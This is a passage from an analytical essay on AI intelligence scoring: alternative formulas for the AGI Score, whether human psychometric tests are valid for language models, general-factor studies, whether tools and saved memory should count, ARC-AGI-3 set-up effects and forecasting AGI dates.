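Fourati also supports his scores with results from other tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 10% in one setting and about 18% in a more powerful version. Fourati points out that these results are much closer to his 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to his 7%, on another difficult test, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

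If the two scales measured the same thing, their scores should have risen together as models improved. ARC-AGI-2 scores have since risen almost to the maximum. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% by the spring of 2026. The November 2026 entries in ARC Prize's *Results* include 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

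Scores also rose outside the largest companies. ARC Prize (2025) lists a winning score of 24% in that year's public competition. A year later the winner reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release for the winning team.

To match the ARC-AGI-2 score of 95.8%, GPT-6.2 would need about 96% on Fourati's measure, which means nearly full marks on all ten components. If even one component were still at zero, its result would be 38% or less. Nobody has published component scores for GPT-6.2, so we can't calculate its actual result. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test hearing or memory over several days, so a high score on it is no evidence that a model has those abilities.

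One ability can improve while another lags. GPT-5.5 can solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but is still poor at recognising the limits of its knowledge. On a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. Claude Opus 4.7 did so about 36% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues use a different test for hallucinations, so these results don't settle how many points GPT-5.5 would earn.

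The match was weak evidence even in 2025, because with enough benchmarks to choose from, one can find a match for almost any number. Fourati's paper lists 17 results for GPT-5.1, a close successor to GPT-5, ranging from 1% on very hard mathematics contests to 94% on easier ones. GPT-5.1's score of 26.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, is close to 24%. But 57% also falls between two of its other scores, 50.8% on a set of tests of factual accuracy and 61.6% on finding details in long texts.

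The two scales have different end points, so there is no good reason to expect 24% on one to equal 24% on the other. A score of 100% on Fourati's measure means full marks on every component, while a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 means that a system has solved that set of puzzles. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that it designs harder ones as AI advances.

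### A second test on 17 benchmarks

Fourati also used those 17 benchmarks to show that his method works with other sets of tests. The benchmarks cover science, mathematics, programming, images, video and long documents, and the scores come from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored highest, with an area under the curve of 67%. This stricter measure is only 5 points below its plain average of 72%.

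The small difference comes partly from the choice of tests. Gemini 3 Pro has no zeros among its 17 scores, so the floor doesn't affect its result. None of the 17 tests checks whether a model remembers something from an earlier session, the ability that lowers GPT-5's result the most. The two figures therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as close to AGI as GPT-5.

Fourati accepts the general point. He writes that no percentage can reflect progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability, and that a system with a bottleneck can't properly be said to have reached a given fraction of AGI. That counts against his own 24% as well as the 57%.

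His table also shows that the choice of formula can change which model is ahead. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% to 56.5%, but Claude has the higher harmonic mean, 17% to 11%. GPT-5.1 is ahead on 13 of the 17 benchmarks, but it scored only 3.5% on a test of reading computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2%. Someone who needs a model to operate a computer could reasonably rank the two differently from someone who needs one to answer science questions.

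### What holds under any formula

One comparison needs no weights, exponents or floors. If one model scores at least as high as another on every component, it is at least as good under any formula in which a higher component score never lowers the total. GPT-5 meets this condition against GPT-4, because it scored higher on seven of the ten components and the same on the other three. It also did no worse on any of the 47 skills. The comparison holds even if the component scores are only ordinal, because it doesn't require comparing a point in one ability with a point in another.

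When each model is ahead on something, as with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, we can't rank them by scores alone. We also have to decide what the model is for, or which abilities matter more. The rule can also be too strict. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, but under a literal reading of the rule the two are unranked because Gemini lost on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, by 76.2% to 76.3%. In practice, one would ignore differences smaller than the likely error in the scores.

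The endpoint also stays the same, because a model with full marks on all ten components scores 100% under any weighting and any exponent.

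## Do tests made for people measure the same abilities in AI systems?

Using any of these formulas means assuming that each of the ten component scores measures the ability it is named after, such as working memory. Psychologists spent decades checking such assumptions for people, but their checks don't automatically apply to a machine, which may get the right answer in a way that no person could.

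In the digit-span test, for example, an examiner reads out a string of digits, and the person repeats it in the same order or backwards. On average, people manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), language models repeated strings of up to 50 digits almost perfectly, and most could reverse between 11 and 20.

The forward digit span test measures how many digits a person can hold in mind after the examiner stops speaking. For a language model, the digits stay in the input and it can go back to them for every digit of its answer, so the test mostly measures accurate copying.

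Recalling digits is a useful test for people because they can hold so little in mind. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) describes working memory as the basis for reasoning, problem-solving and understanding language. A person who loses track after five digits may also have trouble following a long argument, but a model that copies 50 digits perfectly might still fail to follow an argument with ten steps.

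The AGI Score has the same problem. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text, which includes tasks such as picking the nonsense words out of a short list and putting them in alphabetical order. Sorting words requires more than copying them, but here too the words stay in the input while the model works.

### Validity and invariance

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. It has measurement invariance if a score means the same thing in two populations. Psychologists usually check invariance between groups of people, for example to find questions that put one group at an unfair disadvantage. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research in which AI systems take psychological tests, raises the more basic question of whether an ability means the same thing in a language model as in a person.

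We can state the condition by adding a constant to the earlier equation for test scores:

$x_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta + e_j$

Here $\eta$ is the ability, measured in standard deviations from the human average, and $\tau_j$ is the expected score of an average person. As before, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and $e_j$ covers everything else that affects the score. For scores to be comparable, $\tau_j$ and $\lambda_j$ must be the same for people and models.

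Suppose an average person repeats seven digits and each standard deviation of working memory adds 1.5 digits. By this equation, a model that repeats 50 digits would have a working memory almost 29 standard deviations above the human average. It makes more sense to conclude that the equation for people doesn't apply to the model.

A lack of invariance can also make a model look worse than it is. If a person does badly on Raven's matrices, we suspect weak reasoning, but GPT-5 may do badly on the picture version because it can't see the shapes properly.

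Tests of speed are especially hard to transfer. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) adapted a standard adult IQ test, the WAIS-IV, for AI models but left out the speed tests because it found no clear way to give them that would allow a valid comparison with human norms. The AGI Score gives speed ten points, but a model's reaction time depends partly on the computers it runs on, so the same model could gain or lose points when its developer changes the hardware.

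*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the AGI definition with reproducible tests, but points out that standard procedures don't establish construct validity or measurement invariance in machines. It leaves open whether the tasks measure the same property in people and machines, and whether scores mean the same thing for AI systems with different designs. The tests seem less reproducible than the paper suggests, because the score depends heavily on the grader.

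### How a few tests can stand for many abilities

An IQ test covers only a small part of what a person can do. Psychologists can still draw wider conclusions from it because human abilities correlate, typically at about 0.45 to 0.50.

When abilities are correlated, a person's score in one helps predict their score in another. With a correlation of 0.5 between mathematics and memory, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in mathematics to be one above average in memory. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that this person's memory is below average is only about 12%.

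GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. In a person, that combination would suggest amnesia. Inferring the ability to store memories from mathematical ability works for people but fails for GPT-5.

We can't tell how the AGI Score's ten components correlate across AI systems, because scores have been published for only two models. With two models, any two components whose scores both differ between the models have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Researchers have had to use other tests, which have results for many more models.

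### Correlations across 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a positive manifold among AI models, meaning that models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. After removing near-duplicates from 3,862 models in a public repository, they compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

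A model's score on one of these tests was therefore an even better guide to its other scores than it would be for a person. This is evidence that a few tests can represent many, at least for work with text. Some of the difference arises because many of the tests had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable. But the correlation was still 0.63 among the six shortest tests.

The CHC structure carried over less well. Ilić and Gignac predicted that the tests would form four groups under a general factor, each matching one of the theory's broad abilities. When they fitted this model, the estimated variances of two of the four abilities were negative, which is impossible for a real variance. They got a better fit with a general factor and one extra factor that combined knowledge and reading.

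AI models may still have a separate reasoning ability. The study was poorly suited to detecting one, because two of its three reasoning tests were mathematical and none used picture puzzles like Raven's matrices.

### Krakauer's analysis

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of his analysis uses much smaller groups of models.

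He used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This combination is the first principal component. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores.

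Some of the correlation between scores reflects progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so their scores on different tests would correlate even if the abilities had nothing else in common. Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages for the same reason, since both increase with age. Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model with the score expected for its release date. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all the correlations stayed positive, so the general factor isn't just a result of mixing old and new models.

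He then divided the models into four periods, using four benchmarks so that he could include more models:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely related because, if every pair of four benchmarks has a correlation of $r$, the first component explains $(1 + 3r)/4$ of the variance. A correlation of 0.90 therefore gives about 92%. Krakauer concludes that the general factor was strongest when every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and weakened as companies began to specialise.

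The drop to 64% is the most striking result, but it comes from only four models. Krakauer repeatedly shuffled the scores, breaking any link between the benchmarks, to see what chance alone could produce. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20. With only four, this would happen more often, so the 64% for the last period is consistent with anything from no general factor to a strong one. Krakauer accepts that he can't test this period statistically and that none of his analyses confirms a second factor.

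The earlier fall is better supported. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the second period and 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Specialisation is one possible reason. Another is that when most models get close to full marks on a benchmark, the small remaining differences are largely luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this kind of analysis once models reach its ceiling.

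He also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the five remainders add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five benchmarks that count about equally, the average correlation has to be close to −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

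The strength of the general factor depends on how models differ from one another, which isn't the same as how able they are. If every model got full marks on every test, there would be no differences left to correlate and the general factor would disappear. So a weaker general factor does not show that AI is moving away from AGI, although Krakauer suggests it does.

For the AGI Score, the bigger limitation is the range of abilities tested. Neither Krakauer nor Ilić and Gignac analysed tests designed to measure working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing or speed. These six components account for 39 of the 43 points GPT-5 is missing. The evidence that one test can represent others therefore comes almost entirely from abilities GPT-5 already has.

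### Disputes about the human theory

Psychologists disagree about what the correlations mean even in people. Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, proposed that a single general ability explains it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them.

Suppose there are 100 unrelated mental processes and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, close to the figure for people, even though no general ability is involved. AI models could show a similar pattern because they learn from much of the same text, and a model that has learned more of it will do better on many tests.

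Researchers also disagree about how to divide the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They refer readers to two 2019 articles on its strengths and limitations, one by Wasserman and one by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom titled *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*.

The AGI Score depends partly on how it divides abilities. It gives ten points to general knowledge and another ten to reading and writing, although these abilities are hard to tell apart in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which specialist knowledge correlated at 0.91 with reading and writing. Another study found a correlation of 0.85 for the broader knowledge that most adults share. If general knowledge and literacy were combined into one of nine equal components, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 53%.

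### Checks on language models since 2025

Many of the recent validity studies test attitudes or personality rather than abilities. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the questions slightly, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options.

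The researchers also compared the answers with what the models did in realistic tasks. To check for sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and looked for stereotyped language. To check for racism, they asked for housing recommendations for white and Black users and compared the suggested neighbourhoods. The questionnaire scores didn't match this behaviour for any of the three traits. For sexism and racism, better questionnaire scores sometimes went with worse behaviour.

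Yet the questionnaires had passed another common check. People who score high on sexism also tend to score high on racism, and the models' scores showed the expected correlations too. A test can therefore produce human-like correlations in AI models and still fail to predict their behavior.

Personality tests have had mixed results. Jung and colleagues cite two 2025 studies (Peereboom et al.; Sühr et al.) in which the factors in models' answers looked arbitrary and didn't match those in people's answers. An earlier study by Serapio-García et al. found high reliability and validity for eight of 18 models, but its sample came from asking each model to play many different people.

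These results don't transfer directly to the AGI Score. On a questionnaire, a model describes its attitudes, and the description may be false. But a model that solves an algebra problem on an ability test has shown that it can solve that problem, whatever process it used. It is still uncertain how well the model would do on problems that the test left out.

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie AI systems' abilities. Ye and colleagues report that Federiakin (2025), like Ilić and Gignac, found a single general factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and benchmarks, and built a set of general scales from theory instead. They then checked whether those scales could predict how AI systems would do on new tasks, a kind of evidence that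 the AGI Score lacks.

Similar results can also come from different mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examine Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments. Because Centaur successfully predicted people's choices, its developers suggested that it could help explain how the mind works. Da Pelo and colleagues found that in a well-known experiment on learning from rewards, other language models given only a description of the experiment predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The researchers use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding from human-level results that a machine works as a human mind does.

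Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems possess the underlying abilities that humans have. A model could reason well without reasoning as people do. But people's test results generalise partly because people share the same kind of mind, and a model that gets its answers another way may fail on tasks that look to us almost the same as those on the test.

### Training for the test

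Practice can make a test less accurate as a measure of ability. If a child memorises the answers to a vocabulary test, their score no longer reflects their vocabulary well.

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) apply this reasoning to AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve new goals, and argue that someone taking an intelligence test ideally shouldn't even know what type of question to expect, because a person who has practised is showing achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. They concluded that the evidence at the time supported "artificial achievement" better than artificial intelligence. Krakauer attributes a similar conclusion to Ilić and Gignac, but they left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

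The precautions in the AGI definition, such as rewording questions and keeping the Raven's puzzles private, can detect memorised answers, but they can't rule out practice on similar questions. A model might have trained on a million other pattern puzzles, while a person taking the test has seen a handful.

Practice isn't a problem for mathematics or general knowledge, which are supposed to reflect learning. It is more of a problem for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as solving new problems without relying only on prior learning. Some of GPT-5's seven points for reasoning could come from practice on similar problems.

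The problem could get worse if developers start training models to raise their AGI Scores. They could train a model separately on each of the 47 skills, which would raise its score without necessarily improving its other abilities. A forecaster who took the higher score as a sign of general progress would then expect AGI too soon. The strong correlations between benchmarks suggest that skills have so far improved together, though companies may also be training for all the popular benchmarks at once.

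### The objection to measuring intelligence at all

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, reject the whole project. In a December 2025 podcast discussion of the AGI definition, they argued that measuring intelligence in order to rank people is eugenic at its root. They pointed to criticism of Raymond Cattell's writings on race and eugenics, and to a 1994 statement that John Carroll signed after the publication of *The Bell Curve*, a controversial book on intelligence and inequality.

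This history is a good reason for caution about how people use the scores, but whether a memory test measures memory depends on evidence about the test. The AGI Score also doesn't rank people directly, although many people would score below its maximum.

Hanna and Bender also make two objections that don't depend on the history. They say that people who speak of a "gap" between AI and human thinking assume that both lie on one scale, and that anyone who uses a test made for people on machines must establish its construct validity again. Researchers who support psychological testing of AI also require this, and nobody has done it for the AGI Score.

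After reading out the description of the 0 to 100% scale, Bender asks, "Percent of what?" A score can be read as a percentage of the points available on the test, but there is no good basis for reading it as a percentage of intelligence, because nobody has shown that the points measure a single quantity that people and AI systems share.

### Treating the score as a checklist

The best reply to these objections is to treat the AGI Score as a checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI through a large set of tasks that well-educated people can often do, and a system scores 100% by doing all of them. Similarly, a driving examiner can check that a candidate can park and do a hill start without knowing whether both depend on the same underlying ability.

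On this view, it doesn't matter much whether AI models have the same factors as people. CHC theory is useful because it gives a broad list of abilities, which psychologists compiled before anyone had a reason to make the list favor an AI system. A model with a full score would remember new information for days, reason about unfamiliar problems, understand speech and video, and rarely make up facts. That would be an important result even if the model did all this in a way no person does.

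The reply has limits. Graders can try only a sample of tasks for each skill, so they still have to assume that the model can do similar ones. The list may also have gaps, because factor analysis misses any ability that everyone has to the same degree, and nobody would have needed to test for such an ability before there were machines without it.

Even so, the reply works much better for 100% than for 57%. A full score means the model can do everything on the list, but a score of 57% doesn't show which parts it can do. Two models with 57 points each could have as few as 14 points in common. If each of the ten components can take any whole number of points from 0 to 10, about 808 million different combinations of component scores add up to 57.

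People's abilities correlate, so someone who does moderately well on half of an IQ test will probably do moderately well on the other half. To make the same kind of prediction about AI systems, we would need evidence that GPT-5's 57 points make it more likely to earn the other 43. Existing studies barely cover the abilities on which GPT-5 lost those points.

Khoja's forecast falls between the two cases. A model that scored above 95% would be missing at most four points, so we would know a good deal about what it could do. But those four could be all the points for associative memory, and then the model still couldn't learn a new colleague's name and remember it the following week.

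## Should an AI system be scored with or without its tools and saved memory?

A model that can't remember a new colleague's name could save it in a file and read the file the following week. The grader decides whether this counts as remembering, and that decision could change GPT-5's total score by about seven points, as much as it gained over GPT-4 in reasoning.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want workarounds like this to count. They ban external tools in the memory storage tests, where GPT-5 scored zero, and in the tests of hallucinations and of working memory for text.

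### The case for switching them off

One of the two main capability contortions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is using a long context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in place of long-term memory. Developers might paste in all the code for a project, and the model then seems familiar with the project, although it is reading the code afresh. The researchers argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down over days or weeks.

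A person could read roughly 480,000 words in two days. That is about 640,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models process, if a token averages three-quarters of a word. A context window of a million tokens would hold that much text, but a month's reading would need nearly ten million. If the model had to reread the two days' text for each of 100 questions, it would process 64 million tokens, though developers can reduce the computation by storing some of the intermediate results.

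The other contortion is using search in place of reliable recall. A model that often makes things up can look up facts instead, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides the model's inability to dependably recall what it learned in training and its lack of a growing record of its own experience. Searching a database helps with the first problem, but they don't accept it as a substitute for such a record.

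They warn that people who mistake these workarounds for real abilities may misjudge when AGI will arrive. For example, someone who sees an AI system do an afternoon's work might assume that it only needs a larger context window to do a month's work. If the system actually needs a new kind of memory, their forecast will be too early.

### The case against the ban

Critics reply that the definition has no stated rule for telling a workaround from a real ability. Their best example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in logic, which fits the paper's description of a contortion. Yet the graders ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which can use written reasoning, and counted the results. High cost can't be what distinguishes a workaround from a real ability, because training a model is also expensive.

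The line between an AI system and its tools also seems to shift over time. According to the benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), chain of thought began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. A strict ban on outside aids would have excluded chain of thought at first and allowed it a few years later.

Graders also treat search inconsistently, switching it off for the hallucination test but allowing it for questions about recent events. A model with fixed weights can't know about last week's election unless something supplies the news, so on those questions the AGI Score gives credit for using search to work around that limit.

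The critics also say the test assumes an AI system is a single unit, like a human mind. Suppose four programs could do everything an educated adult can when they work together, but none could do much alone. If a grader switched one off, the system would fail the test despite being general.

I don't think this second objection works as well. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might take the form of an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the rest of the model. So they don't require a single undivided network, and the four programs could take the test as one system. But somebody still has to decide which parts belong to the system, because a grader could remove an adapter as easily as a file of notes.

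A system might also be general in practice but score below 100% because the grader has switched off the saved memory it relies on. A forecast of when a system will first score 100% would then give a date for AGI that is too late.

### ARC-AGI-3 with and without retained reasoning

Nobody has published an AGI Score for the same model under both rules, but ARC Prize has published such a comparison for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark has 135 small games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and has to work out how the game works and what the goal is. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

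The score depends on how few actions a model needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, its score for that level is

$S = (h/a)^2$

with a cap slightly above the human level. When the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public. Most games had about ten players each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people beat it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is more than a typical person can do. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. *momom2's Shortform* complains that this way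 of scoring exaggerates the gap between people and AI, and the completion rate supports the complaint.

Even so, the gap was large in the spring of 2026. The best score at the March launch was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* traced the failures of two later models to poor reasoning. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its piece. It kept that belief in the second level, which required pushing, and never recovered.

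In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the company's low scores partly to the test software. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, a method called compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

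OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard software as the fair way to compare companies. But when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September, it ran both set-ups itself and found a large difference:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
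|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard set-up lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both set-ups use the same level, the gap between their scores ranges from 36 to 81 points. With reasoning effort set to none, the second set-up still scores more than 60 points higher, so much of the benefit probably comes from better handling of the history.

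Keeping the reasoning also cut the cost at high effort from about $41,000 to $19,000. In the runs where both set-ups solved the game, the one that kept its reasoning used 49% fewer tokens in total. Rereading everything is expensive, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but a good summary can cost less than either rereading or working things out again.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. That is a reasonable test of note-taking, but it differs from the test people took, because they could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It would therefore be odd to call it a contortion to let an AI system retain its reasoning here.

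Software that contains someone's knowledge of the games differs from retained reasoning, which gives a model only what it produced itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a program from Duke University that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the program. The program's designers had supplied a strategy that worked on the first game but not on the second.

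A forecaster has to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new set-up. In the standard set-up, the score rose 55 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for Astra in September. Switching set-ups raised Astra's score another 37 points, to 99.9%. Someone who compared only 7.8% with 99.9% would attribute all 92 points to the new model.

Other companies' models have since reached or come close to a full score. ARC Prize lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Semafor's report on the benchmark's release, its designer, François Chollet, said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress, but also warns that a full score doesn't prove AGI. That warning still applies, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real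 world is much less tidy.

The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so these results show the value of remembering over minutes but are weak evidence of its value over weeks.

### What AI memory can do in 2026

AI Engineer (2026), a write-up from a developers' conference, lists three places where a system can keep what it learns: the text in its context, an external store such as a file of notes, and its weights. Most of the practical progress has been in the first two. *When Memories Get Good* points out that saved notes work the same way as compaction, since in both a model writes a summary for a later session. It predicts that such memories will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

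*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) surveys the main tests for these systems, which vary widely in length. LongMemEval asks questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, which a person could read in under six hours. BEAM goes up to 10 million tokens, or about a month of reading at 16 hours a day. Some of the AGI Score's memory tests call for a week's worth of experiences. BEAM is long enough to match that, but LongMemEval is not, so a good result on LongMemEval would be weak evidence of how a system would do on the AGI Score's memory tests.

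Both benchmarks check whether a system can answer questions about past information, which is easier than acting on that information. A user might tell an assistant about a new job in March and ask it to fill in a form in April. The assistant could give the right employer when asked and still put the old one on the form. *When Does Memory Help?* introduces MERIT, a test that checks the final result of the assistant's actions, including whether it used the latest information. The AGI Score has a similar task, in which a user reports a new weight and later asks for a calculation that depends on it.

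Short trials can also favour the wrong memory design. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a "tenure crossover", in which the ranking of memory systems changes with how long they have been in use. A developer who chose a system after a two-day trial might find a few months later that another would have worked better.

Learning by updating a model's weights is less mature. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* reserves the term continual learning for systems whose weights change as people use them, which excludes saved chats and document search. Such learning is difficult because new training can damage what a model already knows. Agentic Up's *Continual learning in mid-2026* (2026) cites a survey that found current methods work in limited settings, but smooth learning across tasks and over time remains unsolved. *Are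 we in a continual learning overhang?* argues more hopefully that the path to AGI may be shorter than people expect if newer techniques scale.

Updating a model's weights matters most for skills that are hard to write down. A system can save a note that a client dislikes jargon, but notes probably can't turn a beginner into a good editor. Nobody seems to have run the AGI Score's storage tests on a 2026 system with its saved memory switched on, so we don't yet know how much of the gap notes can close.

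### A consistent rule

Counting only what is stored in a model's weights would be simple, but it would treat similar systems differently. NVIDIA has developed a method in which a model compresses the text it is reading into its weights. If one system recalled a limerick from its weights in this way and another recalled it from a file, only the first would earn a point, even though a user couldn't tell the two systems apart.

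Another option is to test machines under the same conditions as people, as ARC Prize aims to do in its testing policy. This rule works well for ARC-AGI-3, since people keep their thoughts between moves and can't bring a strategy guide. It helps less with long-term memory, because it isn't obvious whether a model's saved notes are more like a person's brain or like a notebook, which a person can't bring to a memory test.

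A better rule would be to grade the whole system as its developer releases it. The developer would have to finalize the system before the test, use the same one for all 47 skills, and add nothing made for the test. Written reasoning, saved notes, the four cooperating programs, and any tools the system makes for itself would all count as part of the system. In one experiment with ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra wrote its own maze-solving program and then extended it to deal with moving guards.

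The requirement to score a single system matters because companies have many models, whose results could otherwise be combined. The AGI Society notes that OpenAI credited its September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations to an internal model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only formalised and checked the result. If that proof were added to Astra's record, the record would describe a system that nobody could use.

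The rule should have an exception for cases where a tool or saved memory supplies the answer. If a model looks up the answers to SimpleQA, the result measures how well it searches, so it shouldn't count towards the memory retrieval component of an AGI score. Graders should therefore publish a second score with these aids switched off, and say which ones they switched off. ARC Prize already does much of this by reporting its two set-ups separately and declaring any use of tools.

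If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about contortions, they would give up little by accepting this rule. A workaround that fails over weeks will also fail a test that lasts for weeks, so banning workarounds changes the score only when they succeed.

A system that learns in use may have different weights in June than it had when it was tested in January. Its score would need a date, and perhaps a record of what it had learned by the time of the test.

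### Seven points and a forecast

Suppose a grader lets GPT-5 use saved notes, and the notes work for everything in memory storage except linking faces, voices and images to names (2 points) and redrawing designs (1 point). GPT-5 would earn the other 7 points, raising its total from 57% to 64% with no change in the model. This estimate is generous because it assumes that GPT-5 can follow a film well enough to take notes on it. If search also brought its hallucination rate below 5%, GPT-5 would gain another 4 points and reach 68%.

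Fourati's stricter measure would change far more. If GPT-5 received 7 points for memory instead of none, its area under the curve would rise from 23% to about 59%.

How far the forecast date moves depends on whether the forecaster applies the same scoring rule throughout. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, a gain of roughly one point a month. If that pace continued, starting from 64% instead of 57% would bring a full score about seven months closer. If the forecaster also measured the pace from GPT-4's original 27% to GPT-5's new 64%, the date would be about 13 months earlier, because the change of rule would look like faster progress.

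Khoja's forecast is even more sensitive to whether notes count, because it is about the first model to score above 95%. Without credit for notes, a model that was perfect at everything except memory storage would score 90%. With 7 points for notes, it would score 97% and pass the threshold, even if nobody had made the breakthrough that he and Hiscott think continual learning needs. Two forecasters who agree on what every future model will be able to do could therefore give very different odds for 2028 if only one of them expects the grader to allow notes.

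## Can a date be read from the rise in the score?

The rise in the score gives only a very rough date. GPT-4 scored 27% in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in August 2025, and simple curves through those two totals reach 95% anywhere from 2027 to 2032. Errors in grading widen the range further. The calculations that follow are an original illustration, not the work of Hendrycks's group or of Khoja, who reached his dates by judging each gap separately. They use the published totals, which give no credit for saved notes.

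### Four curves through the same two points

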